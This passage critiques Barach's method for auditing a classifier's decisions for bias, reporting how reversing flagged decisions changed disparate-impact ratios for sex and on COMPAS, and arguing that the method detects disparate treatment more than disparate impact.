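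Barach also ranked decisions by how much the score changed. The top 5% contained 55% of the people whom the model had rejected because of protected characteristics, while reviewing 5% of decisions chosen by group membership found only 6% of them. The same recalculated scores determine both the ranking and who counts as one of these people, so this isn't an independent test. An auditor who has the scores can list all of these people without a ranking.

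Reversing every flagged decision raised the ratio for sex from 0.078 to 0.449. Most flagged decisions were acceptances, so the overall acceptance rate must have fallen, from 12.8% to about 6.6%. Barach's figures imply that women's acceptance rate rose from about 1.4% to 3.6%, while men's fell from about 18% to 8%. Much of the apparent improvement therefore came from refusing more men. Men already had the advantaged value for sex, so their losses must have come from the changes to race or age. Barach recommends sending flagged decisions to a human reviewer rather than reversing them automatically.

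The ratio stayed below four-fifths because education and working hours, which the audit did not address, also differ between the groups. On COMPAS, reversing the flagged decisions raised the ratio for race from 0.645 to only 0.703.

The method detects something closer to disparate treatment, although Barach presents it as a way to explain disparate impact. It would flag no decisions by a classifier that used neither group membership nor any listed proxy, even if the classifier's disparate-impact ratio were 0.6. If an employer reached a ratio of 0.8 by using a threshold of 0.35 for protected applicants and 0.56 for everyone else, it would meet the four-fifths limit, but the method would flag every protected applicant accepted with a probability between those thresholds.
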